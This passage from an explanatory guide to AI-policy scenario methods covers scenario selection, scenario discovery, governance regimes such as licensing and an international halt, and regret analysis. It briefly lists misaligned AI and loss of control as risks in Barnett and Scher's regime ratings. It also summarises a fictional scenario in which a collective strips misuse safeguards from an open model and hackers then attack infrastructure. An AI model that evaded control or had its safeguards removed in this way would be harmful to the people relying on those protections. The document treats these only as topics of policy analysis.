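|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point and one switch at a time | − − −, + − −, − + −, − − + | −1, −3, −3, 1 | 1 |
| Even number of switches | − − −, + + −, + − +, − + + | −1, 3, −1, −1 | 2 |
| Odd number of switches | + − −, − + −, − − +, + + + | −3, −3, 1, 5 | 2 |

The highest score for any set of four is 2, and only the two sets in the table reach it. Both are clearly better than switching one driver at a time. Each set includes all four combinations of states for any two drivers, so the reader sees capable AI both with and without loose models. The average harm in each set is 0, which is the true average.

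But the "even" set runs only from −1 to 3, while the "odd" set covers the full range from −3 to 5. The distance rule gives no basis for choosing between them because it doesn't account for harm. A team that happened to publish the "even" set would leave out the worst outcome.

The rule can also drop a state altogether. Go back to the official's 16 combinations, with four paces of AI progress. A set of four can use each pace once and have a closest pair at distance 2. Another can use only the stall and the acceleration, twice each, and score 2 as well. The rule is indifferent between them, although the second leaves out the future in which progress continues at its recent rate. (Simple counting also treats a stall and a slowdown as no more alike than a stall and an acceleration.)

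Seeve and Vilkkumaa object to distance rules because such rules can leave out states that the participants thought relevant. In their method, a computer first scores all combinations for consistency and keeps perhaps the best 1,000 or 10,000. It then looks for the smallest set that includes every state of every driver at least once. If several sets of that size do, it chooses the one whose least consistent combination scores highest. Seeve and Vilkkumaa used the method to build scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

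A set of scenarios can include every state of every driver and still combine those states in only a few ways. For example, if C, L and K are all at −1 in one scenario and all at +1 in another, the two scenarios cover every state of all three drivers, but the drivers always move together. It therefore helps to check both the coverage of states and the variety of combinations.

### How diverse the climate storylines are

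Climate researchers share five storylines of how society might develop up to 2100, known as the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Carlsen (2024), in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, gives the distance between each pair, calculated with a method called Scenario Diversity Analysis. A larger number means a bigger difference between two storylines, though the figures are not simple counts of drivers.

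| | Middle of the road | Regional rivalry | Inequality | Fossil-fuelled development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 3.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Middle of the road | | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Regional rivalry | | | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Inequality | | | | 4.8 |

The five storylines are about 4.2 apart on average, but the middle-of-the-road and inequality storylines are only 2.2 apart. Dropping either one would raise the distance between the closest pair to 3.7. Researchers who can run only four of the five would therefore lose the least spread by leaving out one of these two.

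Carlsen also asked ChatGPT 3.5 to compare the texts of the five storylines. It correctly named the middle-of-the-road and inequality storylines as similar. It picked out regional rivalry as unlike the rest, though by the measured distances fossil-fuelled development is very slightly further from the others. It also paired sustainability with fossil-fuelled development, which is half right because sustainability is the closest storyline to fossil-fuelled development, but the closest to sustainability is the middle of the road. The exercise took less than 15 minutes.

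Carlsen considers this a relatively good performance, but it is weak evidence that AI can help build diverse sets of scenarios. It was one conversation about well-known texts, and the model may have learned from researchers' years of discussion about them. The chatbot also compared finished storylines, which is easier than inventing ones that differ. Current models are far more capable and can probably compare texts well enough, but Carlsen's worry that nobody can trace or repeat the reasoning behind such a judgement still applies. Carlsen also points out that the vast majority of sustainability scenarios fall into six familiar types, such as business as usual and regional competition. A model trained on them might well suggest more scenarios of the same types.

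*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg) found that the IPCC's older emissions storylines were not as diverse as they could have been. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) examined six major global sets and rated their diversity as relatively good. It also describes a trade-off, because covering more of the scenario space tends to add redundant scenarios.

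### Starting from where a policy fails

Selecting scenarios by distance ignores the decision they are meant to inform. *Scenario discovery*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 2000s, begins with a policy and looks for the conditions in which it fails. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes the steps. An analyst runs a model over many combinations of uncertain inputs, marks the runs with the outcome of interest, and uses an algorithm to find a short rule that describes the marked runs. In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert said these rules should show where a proposed policy is vulnerable, in a form decision-makers can use. In this method, a "scenario" is a set of futures in which a policy misses its goals (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision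 support*, 2015), rather than a story, which someone still has to write.

Suppose a model of the licensing authority gives the following results for the official's 16 combinations. The results are invented.

| AI progress | Few firms, tests shared | Few firms, tests secret | Anyone, tests shared | Anyone, tests secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | works | works | works | works |
| Slows | works | works | works | fails |
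| Continues | works | works | fails | fails |
| Accelerates | works | fails | fails | fails |

Licensing fails in 6 of the 16. Two numbers show how well a rule describes the failures:

coverage = failures that fit the rule ÷ all failures

density = failures that fit the rule ÷ all combinations that fit the rule

A rule with low coverage misses failures, and one with low density raises false alarms. The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a slice, each time the one whose removal most improves the result. If we use density as the measure, removing the futures in which a few firms hold the models helps most, followed by removing the stall and then the slowdown.

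| Rule | Combinations | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 16 | 6 | 100% | 38% |
| Anyone can get the models | 8 | 5 | 83% | 63% |
| Anyone can get the models, and progress does not stall | 6 | 5 | 83% | 83% |
| Anyone can get the models, and progress continues or accelerates | 4 | 4 | 67% | 100% |

The third row looks like the best compromise, but an official who must avoid false alarms might prefer the last. All the rules that set a condition miss the failure in which a few firms hold the models, progress accelerates and governments keep their test results secret. A second rule could describe that future, but it would make the account more complicated. Ter Horst and colleagues use ease of interpretation as their third criterion, and cite advice to use no more than three or four regions, each with conditions on two or three uncertainties.

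Real cases can be much harder to summarise. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for this work, repeats an analysis by Bryant and Lempert. Of the 882 runs, 89 are of interest. The first rule PRIM finds describes 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100 per cent and its coverage is 51 per cent. But the rule sets conditions on six inputs, and few readers would remember a story that depends on all six.

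Some of the difficulty arises because PRIM sets a separate limit on each input, so its rules mark out a box. In the licensing table, the failures form a staircase because faster progress makes up for tighter access. No single box fits that shape neatly. Ter Horst and colleagues tried an algorithm that can draw slanted boundaries and found that it did no better than PRIM and another established method.

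### Finding the drivers afterwards

In scenario discovery, a team tests how a policy would fare before choosing its drivers, which reverses the usual order. The official began with the pace of AI progress because that was the uncertainty in the OECD's scenarios, but access ranked first in the analysis. A team that had ranked its drivers by discussion might never have noticed the importance of access.

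The reversal is only partial, because the analyst still decides which inputs the model has. The drivers the method finds are also specific to one policy. Suppose the official extends the licence requirement to the cloud companies that run other people's models, and this prevents every failure except the three in the bottom row. The rule "progress accelerates" now has a coverage of 3 ÷ 3 = 100 per cent and a density of 3 ÷ 4 = 75 per cent, so the change in the law has made pace the most important driver instead of access. That makes the method awkward for a set like the British government's, which many people use to test policies its writers have never seen.

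*Robust decision making* turns this dependence on the policy into a procedure. Analysts test a policy across many futures, find where it fails, revise it and test it again, consulting the people affected throughout. They can then compare the remaining versions, for instance by their regret. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well in almost any future, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

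Density and coverage are not probabilities, because they depend on how the official divides up the possibilities. A density of 63 per cent means that licensing fails in 5 of the 8 combinations in which anyone can get the models. If the official split the stall into an early one and a late one, and licensing worked in both, the same rule would cover 10 combinations with 5 failures. Its density would fall to 50 per cent, though nothing about the world had changed. Coverage would stay at 83 per cent in this case, but splitting a state that contains failures would change it too.

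Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, join the two ways of selecting. The example shows why this is attractive. The official could take the six original failures and choose three that are far apart:

- slow progress, models open to anyone, and secret tests
- accelerating progress, models in a few firms' hands, and secret tests
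- continuing progress, models open to anyone, and shared tests

Each pair differs on at least two drivers, and the set now includes the failure that the rules missed. Looking at outcomes would also settle the tie between the "even" and "odd" sets, because only the "odd" set contains the harm of 5.

### Generating the events as well

Distance rules and scenario discovery return combinations of states, and a writer then has to explain how the world gets there. In Polyscene, the program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, an analyst specifies the actors, what each of them wants, what they can do in which circumstances, and the largest number of events a story may have. The program finds every end state it can reach within that limit and returns one sequence of events leading to each. An actor must have a reason for each action, and the events must be connected. The program deliberately leaves out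 stories that end as the organisation expects.

One case has six actors (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) and 65 types of action. The starting relations are those of 1 January 2021, taken largely from a database of news reports, and no two of the countries are at war. Limited to five events, the program returns 8 narratives out of the 32,768 combinations of war and peace among the 15 pairs. Five pairs go to war in at least one narrative. Three of these fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs fought.

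Five pairs drawn at random from 15 would include all three wars about 2 per cent of the time (5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13). But only seven pairs were already classed as hostile or tense in the starting data, and five drawn at random from those seven would include all three wars 29 per cent of the time (5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5). Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars had happened. They seem right to present the comparison as an illustration.

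The budget limits the length of each story, so it first removes the futures in which several things go wrong together. For a few days in June 2025 all three wars were going on at once, but none of the 8 narratives has more than two wars, and the war between Russia and Ukraine appears only by itself. Raising the budget to seven events adds three more outcomes, each with two wars, so the situation in June 2025 is still missing.

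The other case concerns manufacturers that depend on a shipping route. After container lines began avoiding the Red Sea, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants in January 2024. None of the narratives for the Suez Canal includes a halt. In the model, a halt first requires six events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the manufacturer's stock. The program finds the same number of outcomes for Suez with a budget of seven as with five, so a slightly larger budget would not have helped. This was a serious omission for manufacturers, who presumably worry more about halts than about the route the ships take.

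The model for the Panama Canal had a different gap, the lack of a railway. When drought reduced canal traffic, the shipping company Maersk sent some cargo across Panama by rail, and the model could not have produced that story on any budget.

Polyscene also gives each outcome a single cause, because it keeps only the first sequence the search finds. This is why it attributed the diversion from Suez to a blockage, even though the model also allows attacks on ships, which were the true cause. An analyst who wanted to know how many ways an outcome could arise would have to ask for several sequences.

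### Models of AI governance

A computed set of scenarios can include only futures that its model can represent, and few models of AI governance deserve much trust. Trutnevyte and colleagues concluded from the British energy exercises that varying a model's numbers is not enough, and that scenario teams should think harder about structural changes, such as shifts in how energy is governed. Scenarios for AI policy are about governance itself, so a model that holds it constant would be of little use.

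*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that even the influential models of when advanced AI will arrive lack independent validation. It recommends that outsiders challenge the models' main assumptions and compare their predictions with what happens, as people do with climate and economic models. A model of when AI arrives also does not cover whether developers would obey a licensing law or move abroad.

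Two recent works nonetheless recommend robust decision making for AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* proposes that governments develop a broad, representative set of scenarios and identify the capabilities each would require. Because no realistic budget would cover the whole list, governments should favour capabilities that are valuable in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. The paper suggests robust decision making as one way to do this, and warns that governments may otherwise react to whichever risk is getting attention. The advice on priorities seems sound, and governments could follow it with scenarios written by hand.

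*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the discussion site LessWrong, is more ambitious. It calls for an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures, and think tanks could adapt the model to test their own plans. The proposal reports no known effort to do this for AI governance, and it foresees no major hurdles in applying a proven method to a new field.

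That is probably too optimistic. Scenario discovery has a track record in areas such as flood management, where analysts can check a model against past floods. Nobody has comparable data on how governments and AI firms behave when AI systems outperform experts. The proposal mentions that think tanks with versions of the same model might all fail in the same way, though its author thinks the benefits outweigh this. The danger seems larger than that, because a large number of runs can be mistaken for a wide range of futures. If a few firms hold the best models in all ten thousand futures, the set leaves out the same possibility as the official's original four.

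The official could also search for failures without a simulation, by giving five colleagues an empty copy of the 16-cell table and asking each to mark separately where licensing would fail and why. Those 80 judgements would take an afternoon, and anyone can calculate coverage and density by hand. If two colleagues' tables lead to different rules, the colleagues disagree about how licensing works, and the official can include a failure from each table in the set.

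## Building and comparing governance regimes

A *governance regime* is a lasting arrangement of who may build and use AI, under what rules, and who enforces them. Licensing is one such regime. The official might instead prefer to leave companies under light rules, or to join an international halt on developing the most capable systems. Before comparing these regimes, a team has to decide whether to treat governance as a driver inside the scenarios or as a response to test against them.

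### Driver or response

The Government Office for Science keeps British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them, but it admits that it is implausible for the British government to do nothing before 2030. Each scenario therefore omits government action that would almost certainly happen. That is fine for a test, but the scenarios are probably too bleak as pictures of Britain in 2030.

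The scenarios include other countries' policies. Global cooperation is one of the six drivers in the 2026 update by the Government Office for Science, and in the Augmented Growth scenario international standards keep most AI systems secure. Treating these policies as part of the scenarios works well for testing a policy such as retraining workers, which Britain can adopt whatever other countries do. It works less well for testing a proposal that Britain should lead talks on international standards. Such talks have in effect already succeeded in Augmented Growth, and in Take-Off they have failed or never happened, so policymakers can't use either scenario to judge whether a British effort would make a difference.

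A workable rule is to treat whatever the scenarios' user can decide as a response, and whatever other people decide as a driver. American controls on chip exports are a driver for an official in London but a response for one in Washington. A set of scenarios built for one government may therefore need changes before another can use it.

Other teams vary the governance regime from one scenario to the next. They can then ask what each regime needs to work, how it might break down and where it leads. But if each regime appears in only one scenario, readers cannot see how it would fare in another.

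The worst mistake in comparing governance regimes is to vary both the regime and the world around it without saying so. Suppose a team writes three stories: light rules in a world where AI turns out to be safe, licensing in a world where progress is slow, and a halt in a world where AI turns out to be dangerous. A reader cannot tell whether a story ends well because of the regime or because of the world. Comparing every regime in every world would take nine outcomes, and the team has written only three.

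### What a regime consists of

A name such as "licensing" is too vague to test. The team should at least settle who holds authority, what is restricted, how compliance is checked, and who may leave. The official's three options might look like this.

| | Light rules | Licensing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds authority | Companies, which report to a ministry | A national authority | An international body set up by treaty |
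| What is restricted | Nothing in advance, but companies pay for harm | Building or selling the most capable systems without a licence | All development above an agreed level |
| How anyone checks | Companies' own reports | Tests before release, and visits to data centres | Tracking of chips, and inspections across borders |
| Who may leave | A company can drop a voluntary promise | A company can move abroad | A country can withdraw from the treaty |

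Proposals for international AI regimes often use nuclear arms control as a model. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, countries make commitments in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that they keep them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections to an "IAEA for AI": software is diffuse and changes quickly, which makes it harder to monitor than nuclear material; AI develops faster than institutions respond; and countries do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. AI may instead end up with a "regime complex" of several overlapping institutions, in which case a scenario needs to divide authority among them.

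Teams can easily forget to ask who may leave a regime. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want any halt to be sturdy enough to survive changes in domestic politics, unlike the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 after a change of president. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), countries must also believe that others will detect violations and punish them, in extreme cases by military force. Leaders might be unwilling to go that far, but the paper argues that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible for the leaders who sign, but less so for their successors, who may not share the worry.

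The political scientist Daniel Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, offers a longer checklist, with five dimensions on which regimes differ.

- *Centralisation*: a central authority can coordinate and save costs, but separate institutions are harder to capture and can respond to local needs.
- *Monitoring and enforcement*: strict checks make rules more effective if they are well designed, but they are expensive and may slow innovation without preventing harm.
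- *Adaptability*: stable rules let companies plan, but they can become obsolete. The rise of generative AI in late 2022 caught out many of the people working on the EU's AI Act.
- *Leadership*: companies have the expertise and the inside information, while wider participation makes a regime more legitimate.
- *Social scope*: regulators can measure a narrow set of problems, such as bias and privacy, more easily than broad ones, such as global inequality.

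Schiff then describes four existing regimes on these dimensions, as possible models for AI.

| Dimension | Aviation | Climate change | Organic food | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | High, with local implementation | Low | Mostly low | Very low |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Robust and costly | More monitoring than enforcement | Little monitoring, inconsistent enforcement | Moderate, through openness |
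| Adaptability | Mostly stable rules | Adaptive | Still adapting | Adaptive |
| Leadership | Government, with industry involved | Shared by states, industry and civil society | Private sector | Technical experts |
| Social scope | Narrow, mainly safety | Mixed | Moderate | Broad |

Aviation is the only one of the four models with a strong central authority, and also the only one with robust enforcement, mostly stable rules and a narrow scope. The four models therefore cannot show whether strong enforcement needs central authority, or whether strict rules have to be slow to change. Schiff points out that the dimensions are entangled and that some combinations are more feasible than others, but combinations outside these four exist. The AI Act, as Schiff describes it, has a central office and large fines but also provisions for updating its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, a combination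 that a team choosing its regimes from the table would miss.

Most countries have missed their climate targets, which Schiff attributes to weak enforcement and to countries' freedom to withdraw. The five dimensions do not include freedom to withdraw. Schiff expects international AI governance to look much like the climate regime in the near term, with shared principles, national discretion over the details and little enforcement. This is a sensible default for a set of scenarios, as long as at least one scenario departs from it.

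### Four scenarios built on regimes

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and they believe the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They favour the first and call the other three reckless.

| Scenario | What it needs | How it could fail | Where it ends |
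|---|---|---|---|
| *Off Switch and Halt*: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them | Political will; control over AI chips; enforcement everywhere | Countries stop too late or pull out; better algorithms make small, hidden projects dangerous; someone abuses the controls | Development resumes once there is good reason to think it safe, perhaps after decades |
| *US National Project*: the American government races to build superintelligence | A large American lead; tight security; AI that does what its developers intend | The lead is too small; dangerous abilities spread; war; technical limits; misaligned AI; no decisive advantage; abuse of power or political deadlock | The United States controls AI development worldwide, or changes course and halts |
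| *Light-Touch*: companies stay in charge, much as today | Governments that stay out even as AI gains military value; AI that is fairly easy to align; defences that keep up with attacks | Theft of models; racing between companies; terrorism; misaligned AI | One actor dominates, defensive technology protects everyone, or countries reach a verified agreement |
| *Threat of Sabotage*: rival powers hold AI back by threatening each other's projects | A clear view of rivals' work; the means to disrupt it in time | A secret project succeeds; defences improve until sabotage stops working; escalation to war | Unclear; at best, a cooperative agreement like the Off Switch |

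Barnett and Scher rate each scenario low, middle or high on four risks: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and the entrenchment of a bad regime. The Halt is low on the first three and middle on entrenchment. The National Project is high on everything except misuse. Light-Touch is high on loss of control and misuse, and Threat of Sabotage is high on war.

These ratings seem to treat the scenarios unequally. The National Project scores badly partly because it could go wrong in many ways. The Halt is described as "difficult to implement" in a separate list of drawbacks, but this does not seem to raise its ratings. If countries tried a halt and it collapsed after three years, governments that no longer trusted one another might end up in a hurried race. The Halt's low rating for war also seems inconsistent with the possibility of enforcing a halt by military force. A fairer comparison would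 rate the attempt at each scenario, because a government that chooses a halt cannot guarantee that it will succeed.

The table shows that each scenario depends on several conditions, although its name suggests a single driver: political will for the Halt, the American lead for the National Project, government restraint for Light-Touch and fear of sabotage for the last. The National Project, for example, has to avoid all seven failures. If it had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one, and the chances were independent, it would succeed 0.9⁷ = 48 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, it would succeed 21 per cent of the time.

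Threat of Sabotage depends on a comparison of times. Rivals have to notice a dangerous project and disrupt it before it succeeds:

time to notice + time to disrupt < time the project needs.

Suppose a project needs six months, and rivals need three months to notice it and two more to act. The threat of sabotage then works. If AI systems that can do AI research cut the six months to four, the threat fails, even though the rivals' spies and saboteurs are as good as before. Security must also be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing models, but poor enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere.

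The set as a whole depends much more on one driver, the difficulty of making advanced AI safe. Barnett and Scher think this may take decades of work, and they rate all four scenarios on that basis. They also consider the possibility that alignment is easy. The good endings they describe for Light-Touch depend on it, and they note that a rushed National Project might fail even then. But they give no separate ratings for that case. If alignment proved easy enough for hurried developers to manage, the ratings for loss of control would fall in three of the four scenarios, and the case for a halt would rest on war, misuse and bad government. A technical limit on AI progress appears mainly as one way for the National Project to fail. Barnett and Scher state their assumptions openly and refer readers to the arguments for them, but their ratings compare regimes only in a future where making AI safe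 is hard.

The four scenarios are not exclusive either. Barnett and Scher call them illustrative, expect reality to be a mix, and show how one could turn into another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and presents its four "scenarios" as steps that reinforce one another. They are national regulation, an international AI agency, a treaty on AI chips, and a partnership between the United States and its allies to build advanced AI. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. A team should tell its readers whether its regimes are alternatives or parts, because choosing one regime is a different problem from deciding which to build first.

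### A separate matrix for each regime

In cross-impact balance, one matrix normally holds all the influences between drivers. Ross gives each regime its own matrix, so that the regime changes how strongly the drivers push one another. The analyst starts from a base matrix for regime *r* and applies a list of changes φ₁, φ₂, …, φₗ in order:

Mᵣ = φₗ(… φ₂(φ₁(base matrix of *r*))).

In Ross's energy transition example, one regime multiplies every influence to or from the strictness of policy by 1.4. A regime can last for the whole pathway, or a rule can switch regimes partway through.

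In the matrix for AI progress, rivalry and a binding agreement, an expert persuaded the team to change the effect of high rivalry on an agreement from −2 to 0, and the race stopped being consistent. The same two scores could also describe two governance regimes. Without inspectors, rivals cannot trust each other's promises, so the score is −2, and both the race and the slow world with a treaty are consistent. With a standing body of inspectors, the score is 0, and only the world with a treaty is consistent. The arithmetic is the same, but an official can act on a missing inspectorate and cannot act on a disagreement between experts, so a team that confuses the two will mistake its own doubts for policy options.

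To keep such things apart, Ross defines four types of run.

| Type of run | What changes | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| One-off shock | Random disturbances are 4.5 times as strong in one period, 2030 | Where a pathway is fragile |
| Regimes | Each group of runs keeps its own matrix throughout | Which outcomes depend on the regime |
| Uncertain influences | The program redraws the scores in every period, from ranges that widen over time | Outcomes that the central scores hide |
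| Random shocks only | The base matrix stays, and only random disturbances act on it | A baseline for the other three |

The one notable surprise came from the runs with uncertain influences. Emissions were still high in 2050 in 14 of these 500 runs (2.8 per cent), while the share was at or near zero in the other types. These percentages are shares of runs, not probabilities.

Ross points out a flaw in the regime runs. The three regimes differ in both their matrices and a setting that scales the random shocks (0.20, 0.50 and 0.60). The program multiplies each shock by 1 + (setting × size of the score ÷ 3), so shocks to the strongest influences, which score 3, are multiplied by 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6, making them a third larger in the last regime than in the first. Ross chose the settings to make the three sets of results look clearly different. If the results differ, nobody can tell how much of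 the difference comes from the regime rather than the setting.

The same thing can happen to the official. Suppose a team simulates light rules with mild shocks and licensing with severe ones, and finds that 10 per cent of the light-rules runs and 20 per cent of the licensing runs end in a serious accident. Licensing then appears to double the danger. Ross suggests either using the same shocks for every regime or testing every regime at every level of shock. With invented numbers, the results of the second approach might look like this.

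| Runs ending in a serious accident | Mild shocks | Severe shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 10% | 40% |
| Licensing | 5% | 20% |

Licensing halves the accidents in both columns. The team compared the top left cell with the bottom right, which changed both the regime and the shocks, and the extra danger came entirely from the shocks. Keeping the shocks mild for both regimes would have taken fewer runs than filling the whole table, and it would have correctly shown that licensing reduces accidents. But it would have shown a benefit of only 5 percentage points and missed the 20 points that licensing saves when shocks are severe. Testing each of Ross's three regimes in all three settings takes nine groups of runs instead of three.

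Crossing regimes with shocks makes sense only for shocks that the regime does not cause. Barnett and Scher expect an American National Project to alarm other countries, which might join the race or sabotage the project. Because the regime creates that danger, a team that held the risk of sabotage constant across regimes would hide one of the main objections to the project. An earthquake in Taiwan that stops chip production, by contrast, could happen under any regime.

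### Twenty mechanisms in four settings

A regime also needs tools, and which tools are useful depends on who holds authority. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari (2026) examined 20 mechanisms for governing AI while people use it, rather than during training. They include identity checks on customers, filters on model outputs, usage limits, and off-switches. Ansari rated each mechanism as central, supporting, irrelevant or structurally impossible in four scenarios: national regulation, an agreement between countries, industry self-regulation, and control by the cloud platforms through which customers reach the models.

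| Scenario | Central | Supporting | Irrelevant | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| International agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

No mechanism is central in all four scenarios, and six are central in none. Licences for each deployment are central in the national regulator and cloud platform scenarios but only supporting in the other two. Under an international agreement, the central mechanisms are mostly ways of verifying claims, because countries can set up a shared authority to check them. Ansari concludes that a comprehensive regime will probably have to combine the four scenarios. For example, a national regulator might issue the licences and rely on cloud platforms to cut off anyone without one, though neither could stop someone from running a downloaded model on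 their own computers.

The main result depends on which scenarios are in the set. One mechanism, restricting where a model may run, is central in three scenarios but irrelevant in the fourth, self-regulation, because companies cannot enforce borders. If Ansari had left out self-regulation, this mechanism would have been central in every scenario. The result also depends on how each scenario is defined. The companion study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), describes a treaty with a verification body that can inspect every member country, while the later study's scenario also covers looser forms of coordination. Some tools might be central under the strict definition but only helpful under the looser one.

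One person assigned all 80 ratings, based on the products on sale in May 2026. A second rater checked some of Ansari's judgements about how ready the mechanisms are, but not these ratings. They are a good starting point for a team's own table, though the team should expect to change some.

### How the choice of futures decides the policy

The official can now compare light rules, licensing and a halt in the same three futures: slow AI progress, fast progress with safe systems, and fast progress with unsafe systems. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

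| | Slow | Fast and safe | Fast and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Licensing | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Halt | 3 | 2 | 8 |

No regime is best everywhere. *Regret* measures how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future:

regret = best score in that future − the policy's score.

The best scores are 8, 9 and 8, which gives these regrets.

| | Slow | Fast and safe | Fast and unsafe | Worst regret |
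|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Licensing | 2 | 2 | 3 | **3** |
| Halt | 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Licensing is not the best choice in any of the futures, but it has the smallest worst regret, so a cautious official would pick it. If the team had left out the unsafe future, the worst regrets would be 0 for light rules, 2 for licensing and 7 for a halt, and the official would pick light rules. If the team had written only unsafe futures, perhaps in several versions, the worst regrets would be 8, 3 and 0, and the official would pick the halt. The scores are the same in all three cases, so the team's choice of futures determines the policy, though the team may not have intended this.

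Licensing still has the smallest worst regret if the team drops either the fast and safe future or the slow one. The Government Office for Science deliberately left benign futures out of its 2023 set, and doing the same in this example would not change the result. The unsafe future matters most because it is the only one in which light rules fail.

Averages can be distorted in a different way. Over the three futures, licensing averages 6 and light rules about 5.7. If the team splits the slow future into two similar stories with the same scores, light rules average (8 + 8 + 9 + 0) ÷ 4 = 6.25 and licensing (6 + 6 + 7 + 5) ÷ 4 = 6, so light rules now have the higher average. The worst regrets do not change, because a duplicate adds no new worst case. This is a good reason to prefer regret when nobody can say how likely the futures are.

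If people are willing to talk about probabilities, the table shows what they need to argue about. Let *p* be the chance of the unsafe future, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The expected scores are then

- light rules: 8.5(1 − *p*)
- licensing: 6.5(1 − *p*) + 5*p*
- halt: 2.5(1 − *p*) + 8*p*

Light rules are best if *p* is below 2/7 (about 29 per cent), licensing is best if it is between 2/7 and 4/7 (about 57 per cent), and a halt is best if it is higher. Leaving out the unsafe future amounts to setting *p* to zero. Barnett and Scher come close to setting it to one, since they judge every regime on the assumption that AI will develop fast and be very hard to make safe. Someone who disagrees with their ranking should probably dispute that assumption first.

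The table also shows that the three separate stories would have misled readers. Light rules score 9 in the safe world, a halt scores 8 in the dangerous world, and licensing scores 6 in the slow world. From these scores, readers would rank licensing last, although it has the smallest worst-case regret of the three.

The halt's score of 8 assumes that it holds. *The Closing Window* gives two reasons why it might not: AI development could spread to more countries, all of which would have to agree, and a long conflict between the United States and China could rule out cooperation. Suppose a failed halt leaves the world no better off than light rules would, with a score of 0. An attempt with a 50 per cent chance of holding is then worth 4 in the unsafe future, less than the 5 for licensing. The chance would have to be above 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5 per cent, for the attempt to beat licensing even in this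 future, which suits a halt best.

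## Writing out the storyline

A combination of driver states describes 2030 but not how the world gets there. The official also needs that storyline, because it shows when there will still be time to act. To write it, a team has to decide who changes each driver, why, and in what order events happen.

### From a combination to a sequence

The official chose one of the futures in which licensing fails. In it, AI progress continues at its recent rate, anyone can get the most capable models, and governments share their safety test results. If a few firms hold those models today, the writer has to explain why someone would publish one. A company that sells computing power has a reason to, since it earns more when models are free and customers spend their money on running them. Wack's planners at Shell made progress the same way, by asking what each oil producer wanted.

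The next step is to add dates. The law and the hiring take two years, so the authority opens at the end of 2028. If the company publishes its model early in 2028, copies have spread around the world by the time the authority opens, and licensing can't undo that. If the company waits until 2029, it has to apply for a licence. The authority refuses, and a foreign subsidiary publishes the model instead. Both stories end in the same cell of the official's table, but the first calls for a temporary rule that takes effect sooner, and the second for an agreement with other governments.

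The date of publication is therefore a *branch point*, an event that could go more than one way, where the official would want to act differently depending on the outcome. Finally, the writer lists what every version holds fixed, which here includes the pace of progress, the sharing of tests, and parliament passing the law on schedule. The last is easy to forget because nobody chose it as a driver.

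### Shared openings and a split ending

The Centre for Future Generations drafted its ten narratives year by year, on the grounds that a single year can change the strategic position in AI. It also explained why some developments were missing from a scenario, such as the release of a powerful open-weight model.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the finished stories. The first scenario, the Plateau, opens with four baseline assumptions: extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns because developers have used up the good data; AI agents keep failing at long tasks; businesses take years to adopt AI; and investors lose interest in ever-larger data centres. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, tries one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model so far, and the story branches depending on the result.

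In the ending called *A Bright Winter*, the new system is only slightly better. AI shares crash, and people spend the next few years learning to use what they have. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, the run succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods. Four months later a second company, OmniAI, matches the result. It has always believed in openness, so it publishes its model, with new safeguards against misuse. In December 2027 a research collective removes the safeguards without making the model worse, and hackers use it against retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

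The actors have believable motives, and each step follows from the one before. But the training run leads to mayhem only because rivals also learn the methods, OmniAI publishes, and the safeguards fail. Neither ending shows a world where the run succeeds and the safeguards hold, though an official deciding about open models would most want to compare that world with *Decentralised Mayhem*. The baseline list should also contain only what stays true in every ending, but its first item is that AI capabilities "hit a hard ceiling", and the second ending begins with a model that breaks through it.

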